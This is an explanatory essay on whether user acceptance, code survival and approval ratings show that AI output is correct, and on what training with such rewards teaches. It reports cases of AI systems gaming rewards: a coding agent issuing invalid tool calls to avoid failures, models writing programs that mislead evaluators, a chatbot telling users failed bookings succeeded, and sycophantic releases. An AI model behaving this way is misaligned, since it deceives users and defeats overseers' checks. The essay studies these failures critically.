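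GitClear, a company that analyses software projects, raised the concern that AI-written code is disposable. It reported that developers were reverting or updating a growing share of new lines within two weeks as coding assistants spread. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested this concern using 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that developers can review before merging it into the code. The researchers tracked each line from the merge until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

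| Who wrote the pull request | Lines changed within 14 days | Lines changed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor or Claude Code | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin, a more autonomous agent | 12.0% | 38.0% |
| Human developers | 9.6% | 34.5% |

These percentages weight every pull request equally, however many lines it added. Within the same project, lines from the first group of agents were 24% less likely than human lines to be changed at any given moment. Devin's lines showed no clear difference. The figures combine small edits, rewrites and deletions, so they don't show how often developers reverted AI-written code.

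The results are good evidence that developers don't quickly throw AI code away, but much weaker evidence that the code is correct. Rahman and colleagues point out that code may survive because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. To look for late-emerging defects, they compared the reasons developers gave for later changes. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to AI code and 32.5% of those to human code, a small difference that could be due to chance.

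Those percentages also show that most changes weren't bug fixes. Developers change correct code to add features, reorganise it or keep up with other software. A file's history is a better predictor of later changes than its code. Given two AI-edited files, only one of which was later changed, a simple model using only file size and recent changes ranked the changed file higher 78% of the time, compared with about 70% for models that analysed the code.

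Survival is therefore evidence of correctness only where people have a reason to return to the code. Suppose 90% of an assistant's code is correct. In a busy part of the project, developers change 30% of the correct code within six months for unrelated reasons, and they find and change 80% of the wrong code. In a quiet part, they change 2% of the correct code and 5% of the wrong code.

| Invented figures, after six months | Busy code | Quiet code |
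|---|---|---|
| Correct code that survives | 70% | 98% |
| Wrong code that survives | 20% | 95% |
| Overall survival rate | 65% | 97.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of survival | 3.5 | 1.03 |
| Probability that surviving code is correct | 96.9% | 90.3% |

Code in files that nobody opens survives much more often, but its survival is almost no evidence that it was correct. Comparing two assistants by survival rate would favour the one whose code ended up in such files.

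Some wrong code survives even in busy files because it never runs. A payment system might contain a faulty routine for refunds that cross the end of a tax year, and developers can edit the lines around it every week without triggering the fault. A log of how often each line has run would help, because the number of runs a line has survived is better evidence that it is correct than its age. But a line can run every day and produce a wrong figure that nobody checks.

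### When the method decides the answer

Researchers disagree about whether AI code survives longer than human code. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compare their findings with those of five other studies. One found that human lines survive longer than lines from every agent it examined. Another found no significant difference in survival but 49% more corrective changes to AI code. A third found that AI pull requests had 62% higher odds of needing a fix within 30 days.

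To find out how much of this came from method, Rahman and colleagues analysed one set of code in 88 ways. They varied choices such as whether to count lines or pull requests and whether to count renaming a variable as a change. For the more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, these choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

For Devin, the result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single update can change thousands of lines in one project, and after the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. None of the comparisons within projects showed a difference.

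Including third-party or generated code can also distort the result. About a third of the lines in the human-written pull requests were in folders for such code, which developers often replace in bulk. When every line counted equally, including these folders raised the share of human lines that someone changed from 30.1% to 50.3%.

Counting only bug fixes should give better evidence of errors than counting every change, but it requires identifying the fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did (0.69 to 0.72). In the researchers' first study, one version of the rules searched for "auth" as a sign of security work. It also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that AI agents add to their changes, and so made security and testing work on AI code look several times more common than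 it was.

Every line in these studies had already passed whatever checks the project applied before merging, so the results exclude AI code that developers rejected and can't separate the agent's effect on survival from the reviewers'. In an audit of 325 of the AI pull requests, 22% also had substantial changes from both the agent and a person. The pull requests date from August 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do better or worse.

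In clinical notes, an error can spread as well as survive. Sorin and Klang (2026) warn in *AI Scribe Safety* that once a doctor signs a note, people and software may copy, summarise and code its contents or feed them into other AI tools. If a note wrongly lists diabetes, the diagnosis may appear in five later documents. A reader could take these as confirmation, although they all come from the same mistake.

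### Checking the signals themselves

Combining these signals doesn't always give stronger evidence. Suppose a doctor spends a minute on a draft and leaves it unedited, and the draft then stays in the patient's record for a year. That would be surprising if the draft contained an obvious error, but expected if it omitted a symptom that nobody remembers. For that kind of error, each signal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so does the combination.

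As with acceptance, a developer can estimate these ratios by auditing a random sample, which should include suggestions that people accepted quickly, left unedited or never returned to. The developer should report results separately for each kind of error, because a signal that is good at detecting crashes may be useless for detecting omissions.

| Signal | What it measures | Errors it misses | Independent check |
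|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Time from a suggestion appearing to the next recorded action | Errors that a reader looks at without recognising, and omissions | Plant known errors and compare how often people catch them after short and long pauses |
| Edit distance and translation edit rate | Amount of text that people change | Errors that nobody changes. Serious errors with one-word corrections barely register | Have experts compare the final text with the original source, such as a recording, and rate the seriousness of each error |
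| Survival of text or code | Time until someone changes or deletes it | Errors in material that nobody reopens, runs or verifies, and errors that people copy | Test or audit a random sample of surviving material, including code that rarely runs |
| Later bug fixes | Defects that someone found and corrected | Defects that nobody has found, and fixes with unclear descriptions | Test the code directly, and have people label a sample of the changes |

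## What a system learns when acceptance is its reward

Acceptance rate can be good enough for choosing between finished versions of an assistant and still be a bad target for training one. A developer who compares three versions by acceptance rate can, at worst, pick the wrong one. Training with acceptance as the reward is riskier because it makes a vast number of small adjustments to the model and keeps those that raise acceptance, whatever the reason.

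### Two ways to earn the same reward

If a model earns 1 for each accepted suggestion and 0 for any other, its average reward is simply its acceptance rate:

expected reward = q × a1 + (1 − q) × a0

Here q is the assistant's accuracy, a1 is the share of correct suggestions that users accept, and a0 is the share of wrong ones they accept. If q is 0.9, a1 is 0.95 and a0 is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.905. Training can raise it in several ways.

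| Invented figures | Accuracy | Wrong suggestions accepted | Expected reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 50% | 0.9050 | |
| A tenth of the errors disappear | 91% | 50% | 0.9095 | 0.0045 |
| Errors become five points more acceptable | 90% | 55% | 0.9100 | 0.0050 |
| Every suggestion becomes one point more acceptable | 90% | 51% | 0.9150 | 0.0100 |
| All errors disappear | 100% | none left | 0.9500 | 0.0450 |
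| Errors become as acceptable as correct suggestions | 90% | 95% | 0.9500 | 0.0450 |

Making errors slightly more convincing increases the reward more than removing a tenth of them. A more confident tone that makes every suggestion one point more acceptable increases it by twice as much as making errors more convincing. In the last two rows, a perfect assistant and one whose errors nobody can spot receive the same reward, so training will tend towards whichever is easier to reach. Removing an error may be harder than making it look better, because it may take knowledge that the model lacks rather than only a change of wording.

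The reward for accuracy also shrinks as errors become more convincing. Each point of accuracy adds a1 − a0 points to the reward, so if users accepted 80% of wrong suggestions, removing a tenth of the errors would add only 0.0015. But an accurate assistant gains little from making its few errors more convincing. At 99% accuracy, raising the acceptance rate of errors by five percentage points adds 0.0005.

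Training on acceptance can still make an assistant more accurate, at least at first. Suppose half of its errors are obvious and users accept 10% of them, while the other half are convincing and users accept 90%. The developer trains the model to produce each kind of suggestion as often as it appears among the accepted ones, then repeats the process with new acceptances.

| Invented figures | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
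|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 50% | 82% | 89% |
| Acceptance rate | 90.5% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 1.9 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

The first round of training removes nearly half of the errors, but the second removes few because almost all the remaining errors are convincing. By then, acceptance is very weak evidence of correctness, so further training mostly improves presentation.

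Some errors can even become more common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy, or agreeing with people at the expense of the truth, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. In the example above, convincing errors make up 5% of all suggestions and just under 5% of accepted ones, so their share hardly changes. If users accepted them 98% of the time, perhaps because the errors confirmed what the users already believed, their share would rise to 5.4% after one round.

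### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor's account of training its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions gives a view of this kind of training in a real product. As Jackson and colleagues described it on March 26, 2026, each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and updates them.
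3. It runs the new version through a set of evaluations to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The speed matters because it means users are reacting to the same version that Cursor is training, or nearly the same one. Jackson and colleagues explain that the reward is noisy even then, and that training on reactions to an older version would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

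In an A/B test of improvements to Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in complaints. The results suggest that users liked the new version slightly better, but they don't show whether it made fewer mistakes, because edits with unnoticed errors also stay in the code.

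Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt averages −0.4, so an invalid call scores higher. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

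In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward function set no point beyond which asking more would reduce the reward, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

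In both cases, Composer exploited how Cursor scored the feedback, and neither case shows users being deceived. A broken tool call doesn't convince anyone that bad code is good, and a user can see that a question isn't an edit. In terms of the formula, Composer kept likely failures out of the average rather than making its errors more acceptable. Cursor's completion model also does this when it shows nothing, but Cursor intended that behavior.

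Rewards that don't depend on users have similar problems. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the next version learned mainly in simulated coding sessions, with a reward based on whether its code was correct, concise and well engineered. During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used no tool except the terminal. The team added rewards to correct such habits.

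### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether training on approval makes errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems, and the researchers checked each program with an average of 34 unit tests. Both models were small even for 2024.

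During training, automated checks judged the answers instead of people. For the reading task, the reward came from a second model trained to imitate human judgements. One version of this model learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another from general preferences on ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had first observed that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

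Real people then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, the 10 student programmers had 10 minutes per program, and both groups earned more when they judged correctly. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it changed how people judged them.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
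|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns are estimates of a0 from questions the models got wrong both before and after training. The likelihood ratio of the programmers' approval could have been at most 3.4 before training and 2.1 afterwards, even if they had approved every correct program. For readers in the first row, the limit fell from 2.4 to 1.5.

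Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 seconds before, and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become careless. Anyone judging by reading time would have thought they were checking a little more carefully. But the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious slips that people look for first. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program for the same problem, but only the worse program passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the reading task, the trained model made up more believable evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

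Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. So the training method could improve answers when it rewarded correctness.

The programming result partly reflects weak tests, since a model trained to pass two easy tests will predictably write programs that pass easy tests. The researchers chose that reward because it resembled what their evaluators did. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other, 0.63. A more serious limit is that nobody had to use the answers afterwards. A programmer who has to maintain the code might spend more than 10 minutes checking it, though many accepted completions are checked for only a few seconds.

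### Feedback from people who can't see everything

Checking is even harder when users can't see the evidence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Simulated users tended to respond badly when the chatbot mentioned the error.

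Over a few rounds of training, the chatbot stopped telling users that the booking had failed. It told them that it had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or questioned whether they should travel at all. The researchers then used another model to remove conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to falsely claim success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

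An average can also hide serious failures. In a setting where users discussed personal problems and only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm. Scores on existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often stayed about the same, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

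Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often such training would go wrong in a real product. For personal advice, the risk depends heavily on how many people actually reward harmful encouragement. The booking case needs a weaker assumption, because even a sensible user can give a thumbs-up to a false report if nothing on the screen contradicts it.

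Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain mathematically why this happens. In their model, a person sees only part of what an assistant did, forms a belief about the rest and gives feedback based on that belief. Standard training then maximises how valuable the assistant's work appears to be. Apparent value and true value are related as follows:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

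Suppose the best possible assistant does work worth 6, but people underestimate it by 1, so it appears to be worth 5. Training on feedback produces another assistant whose work appears to be worth 7 but is really worth 4. The difference between apparent and real value has risen from −1 to +3. By the equation, that can happen only if people overestimate the second assistant's work more, underestimate it less, or both.

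Lang and colleagues describe two faults an assistant can have. In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better partly because people overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up some true value to keep people from underestimating it. Their theorem covers cases where the same events always look the same to the person. If no assistant both looks best and is best, the one that looks best must show at least one of these faults compared with the one that is best.

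One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose, using invented values, that a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6, and a package the assistant never tried to install is worth 0. If the user sees no message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value that outcome at −0.6 on average. This is better than −5, so their feedback favours hiding the error. An honest error message would get better feedback only if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

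Overjustification happens when the user is too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a user who doubts that it happened rewards the assistant for printing a long log. The user would have been better off without the log, which the assistant prints only because the installation would otherwise seem to have failed.

A developer who knew what users believe about the parts they can't see could try to correct for those beliefs during training, much as search engines correct for results that people never looked at. The researchers tried this in four simulated cases based on the two examples. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three cases. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so feedback could not reveal how much the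 user objected to the suppression. The correction also requires accurate knowledge of users' beliefs, which may differ from one user to the next.

### Approval as a reward in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began restoring the previous version three days later.

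OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this change and others together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. The A/B test couldn't independently check the new reward, because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings.

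The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. A thumbs-up also differs from an acceptance because it is an explicit judgement. But both record a person's immediate reaction, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

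Later in 2025, Han, Chen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would respond to a reply with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and tested each with at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
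|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, trained on the preferences of expert annotators. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye before the conversation had finished, and repeated it turn after turn. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta's chatbot learned to ask too few questions because its reward favoured replies that closed a conversation, whereas Composer had learned to ask too many because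 its reward made questions safe.

Before any of this training, the reward model's average score across 10 earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that real users gave. Those versions hadn't been trained directly for hearts, so the result supported using the score to compare them, but it didn't show what would happen to helpfulness once the score became a target. Han and colleagues also found the reward model poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so training to raise its score would give little protection against factual errors.

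A reward model can also stop predicting how users react. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with for entertainment and company. The goal was engagement, and the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version higher than the one before it 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. But in an A/B test, one measure of engagement was almost unchanged and the other fell by 2.9%.

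The team now treats a score above 65% as a warning. It used predictions of thumbs-up reactions and continued conversations only to select training examples, and Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question. Their case shows why a rising reward isn't reliable evidence even that users will react better, though it doesn't involve acceptance or correctness.

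### Whether every exploit becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor respond to these worries by arguing that real users object when a model cheats, so each attempt to game the reward becomes, in effect, a bug report that helps improve the training. The cases above give this argument some support, depending on who noticed the problem.

| What training produced | What revealed it |
|---|---|
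| Composer asked questions in place of making edits | Cursor's monitoring of how often it edited |
| GPT-4o flattered users | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring after release |
| Meta's chatbot kept saying goodbye | Researchers reading the replies |
| Meta's twelfth character model scored too well | An A/B test of engagement |
| Wrong programs passed evaluators' checks | The full set of unit tests |
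| The chatbot reported failed bookings as successful | The researchers' view of the tool's errors |

The first four problems either annoyed people or changed something that the developer was watching, so a developer with a fast training cycle can correct the reward and release a better version within hours. In the last two, however, the people giving feedback approved of the bad answers, and the researchers found the problem only because they could see the right answer.

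If training makes errors more convincing, a0 rises and so does the reward. Users complain less, edits persist longer and the acceptance rate goes up. The developer gets no bug reports, and the model appears to have improved on every dashboard metric. So the argument holds only for failures that users or monitors notice.

Some errors are discovered only later. A traveller without a ticket will find out at the airport, and a company may discover a security hole after an attack. But if Cursor released a version every five hours, a fault that took 30 days to discover would be found 144 versions later. By then, training would have rewarded the behaviour many times, and the complaint might be hard to trace to the suggestion that caused it.

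### Tests, held-out evaluations and delayed outcomes

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness itself wherever software can test it. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy rose and people were misled less often. But their main programming experiment also rewarded passing tests, and the two easy tests it used weren't enough. A model can learn to pass whichever tests it trains on, so a developer also needs tests that aren't used in training.

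That is the purpose of a held-out evaluation. Cursor checks new versions of Composer on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. These tasks resemble ordinary work more closely than many public benchmarks do. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public sets, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor says these tasks avoid contamination, where a model has already seen the answers in training. It replaces them with harder ones as the models improve.

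A held-out evaluation can reveal only the faults it measures. OpenAI's evaluations did not test for sycophancy, and the standard tests that Williams and colleagues used missed behaviour that appeared with a small group of users. Very frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new version is 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the last, a loss too small for the evaluation to detect. After 144 versions, accuracy has fallen by about 14 points. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the trend.

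Auditing a random sample of suggestions would also let a developer track a0, the rate at which users accept wrong suggestions, during training. A rising reward means training is working if accuracy has improved, but the developer should stop if the reward is rising because users accept more of the errors. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, telling an a0 of 50% from one of 55% takes about 1,600 wrong suggestions from each version. At an error rate of 10%, the developer would have to check about 16,000 suggestions per version. This is feasible for code with good automatic tests, but hardly for medical notes that experts have to read.

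Another option is to ask for feedback only after the consequences are known. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after a person acts on the AI's answer, then asking for feedback, which avoids months of waiting. In the booking example, the user would rate the chatbot after learning that there was no ticket. The AI has less influence over that rating than over one based on the user's expectations, which it may have shaped. *RLHS* gives a mathematical argument that such hindsight generally reduces misalignment. The benefit depends on simulating the consequences accurately, and a simulated project that runs without trouble won't expose a hidden bug in the code.

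Developers can also train on several later reactions instead of one immediate reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts a range of user behaviours over different periods. If one rises while others get worse, the developer can see that the model may be gaming the reward and can count particular behaviours for or against it. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues warn, though, that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a product, are much harder to predict from a single reply. These signals are also still reactions, and someone can be satisfied for years with a wrong answer.

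Coding agents may make delayed feedback more common without any change in method. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between exchanges with the user. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. People can judge whether a finished program does what they asked, but it contains far more code than a single edit, and they may never open most of it.

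## What happens when an assistant learns from one person's acceptances

People overlook different things, so when an assistant learns from thousands of users, others often reject a mistake that one user accepts, and the rejections outweigh the acceptances. When an assistant adapts to a single user, nobody else rejects the mistakes that user overlooks. A small team may not be much safer, because colleagues who trained together or copy from the same templates can overlook the same mistakes.

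### A wrong date in a contract

Suppose a lawyer in London learned to write dates in the United States. In the firm's contracts, 03/04/2026 means 3 April. The assistant sometimes puts the month first and writes 3 April as 04/03/2026, which the other party will read as 4 March. Month-first dates look normal to the lawyer, who never notices the mistake and accepts every draft that contains it. The lawyer also rejects 20% of the drafts with a correct date because the date looks wrong.

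Initially, 10% of drafts have the wrong date. The developer trains the assistant on the accepted drafts in repeated rounds, as in the earlier example of obvious and convincing errors. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct date by the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, which is the acceptance rate for correct dates divided by the rate for wrong ones. This lawyer accepts 80% of correct dates and all of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 0.8 and correct dates become rarer with every round. Suppose the assistant instead learns from ten lawyers, and the other nine accept every correct date and only 20% of the wrong ones. Together, the ten accept 98% of correct dates and 28% of wrong ones, so the ratio is 3.5 and wrong dates soon nearly disappear.

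| Invented figures | Before training | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer, drafts with a wrong date | 10% | 25% | 51% | 91% |
| One lawyer, acceptance rate | 82% | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Ten lawyers, drafts with a wrong date | 10% | 0.02% | almost none | almost none |
| Ten lawyers, acceptance rate | 91% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After 20 rounds, both assistants have an acceptance rate of 98%, but one of them gets the date wrong nine times out of ten.

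The mistake spreads because the lawyer not only misses wrong dates but also rejects some correct ones. If the lawyer accepted both formats equally often, the share of wrong dates would stay at about 10%, apart from chance. Any habit that led the lawyer to accept the correct version slightly less often than the wrong one would have the same effect. With ten lawyers, the mistake would spread only if more than eight of them had this habit.

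To break the loop, someone or something other than the lawyer has to check the dates, and the result has to reach the training data. If a software rule removes drafts with wrong dates from the accepted examples, the mistake stops spreading once the rule catches more than 20% of them. A colleague who only corrects the final contract protects the client, but the original acceptance stays on record and the assistant keeps learning from it. The developer could also mix in examples from other users or stop the assistant from learning date formats. A missed deadline might also reveal the problem, but perhaps not for months.

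*PersonaEdit* (2026), a paper on changing a language model separately for each user, lists amplifying users' biases as a possible risk but doesn't measure this effect. It also notes that undoing such changes may be difficult in practice. A developer who finds the wrong dates after 20 rounds would need an older version to return to.

### Ten seconds to press Tab

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how to build a training loop like Cursor's with Continue, an open-source coding assistant, and RLinf's own training software:

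1. Continue shows a completion. If the user presses Tab, it reports an acceptance. If the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, it reports a rejection.
2. RLinf's software uses these reports as rewards to update the model, then sends the new version back to the editor.
3. An A/B test compares the new version's acceptance rate with the old one's. If the rate is higher, the new version replaces the old one.

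None of these steps tests whether the code works.

The ten-second rule also mislabels some reactions. It counts a rejection when a programmer types out the suggested code by hand, answers the phone, or checks the documentation and presses Tab after 12 seconds. It counts an acceptance when a programmer presses Tab but deletes the code a moment later.

Treating slow acceptances as evidence against a suggestion may do the most harm. An adult reads about 40 words of ordinary English in 10 seconds, and a block of unfamiliar code can take much longer. Programmers who take their time are more likely to have checked the code, so their acceptances are some of the best evidence that it is correct. An assistant trained this way on one careful programmer's acceptances could end up offering mostly short, familiar code.

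RLinf didn't have enough real users to test the loop, so it used another AI model in their place to score each completion from 0 to 10. After training on about 3,000 Python examples, a small model's average score on 1,000 other examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9. A model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters scored 6.5. The result suggests that the training software works, but without people pressing Tab to accept completions, it can't show how well the ten-second rule works.

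### Learning from the user's next message

A developer can't tell from an acceptance what the user liked, whereas a reply such as "I said YES or NO only" identifies the problem. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again and gave some feedback on the previous answer in 26.5% of their messages, but expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

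In one of the paper's methods, a model uses this feedback to rewrite its earlier answer and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. Real feedback can be harmful or inconsistent, so the researchers discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, and apply a further quality filter. They had another AI model act as the user and measured how often it preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones. Training raised this win rate by 23.4 percentage points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it.

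Training on conversations from 1,268 people also gave better results than training on the same amount of data from 10 people. This suggests that a few people's feedback is a poor basis for an assistant that others will use. The test covered a wide range of users, so it doesn't show how well the model trained on data from 10 people would have served those 10.

In a separate experiment, training on corrections raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The corrections came from simulated users, who told the model which step was wrong in maths solutions that people had already marked. This is good evidence that a model can learn from accurate corrections, but real users sometimes object to correct answers.

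Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a method that needs no rewrite. The model calculates how likely it was to write each word of its answer, then calculates this again with the user's next message in view:

training signal for a word = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Training makes a word more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the user asks for a more formal email, for example, words such as "Hey" get a strong negative signal.

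The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its scores on tests of knowledge, maths and coding also rose slightly. When they trained it on randomly chosen conversations instead, the gain in following instructions was smaller and the maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

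This method filters out some noise automatically. If a user receives a draft email and then asks "What is 27 × 4?", the signals are close to zero. This is safer than rewarding acceptance, which would give full credit to an error that the user overlooked. But Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a change of topic sometimes slightly reinforces the previous answer. A lawyer who moves on to the next clause could therefore still reinforce a wrong date, and a lawyer who complains about a correct date would send a much stronger signal. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and it has no independent way to detect an honest mistake either.

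*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to judge each reply to the assistant. The model rates several times whether the reply shows that the assistant did well (+1), badly (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward. The model also writes a hint for training, but only if the reply contains a meaningful correction.

The test used three simulated users: a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. When all three trained one shared assistant, it took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences, compared with 15.0 for separate assistants. Two systems that stored information in memory instead of retraining the model took 15.1, so for a single user, retraining was barely faster.

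An assistant passed this test if its first answer met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. For the teaching assistant, grading counted as detailed enough if it was at least 100 tokens long, so long but incorrect grading would have passed.

An assistant can also learn from one person without any record of their reactions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes training an assistant to continue text as its human author did, on the assumption that people would accept their own words. That is a reasonable way to learn someone's style, but an assistant trained this way on the London lawyer's old contracts, which are full of month-first dates, would probably learn to write dates in that format too.

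### How a small bias grows

Glickman and Sharot also used the face-judging task described earlier to test whether people and AI systems can make each other more biased. Fifty people first did the task alone. Exactly half of the sets of faces were more sad than happy, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65.3% of new sets as more sad, although again only half were.

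Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network. With it, they averaged 56.3%, and reached 61.4% by the last 50 sets. Because they answered first, they couldn't have copied the network's answer to each set, so they must have picked up its bias from earlier rounds.

The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. A new group saw the first group's answers and then judged other sets. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the first group. When another group worked with the new group's answers, its rate of choosing "more sad" went from 50.6% to 51.5%, also not a significant change.

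People's beliefs about their partner also affected the rate. It reached only 55.3% by the end when the researchers said the network was another person, and rose to 54.6% when they said the human answers came from an AI.

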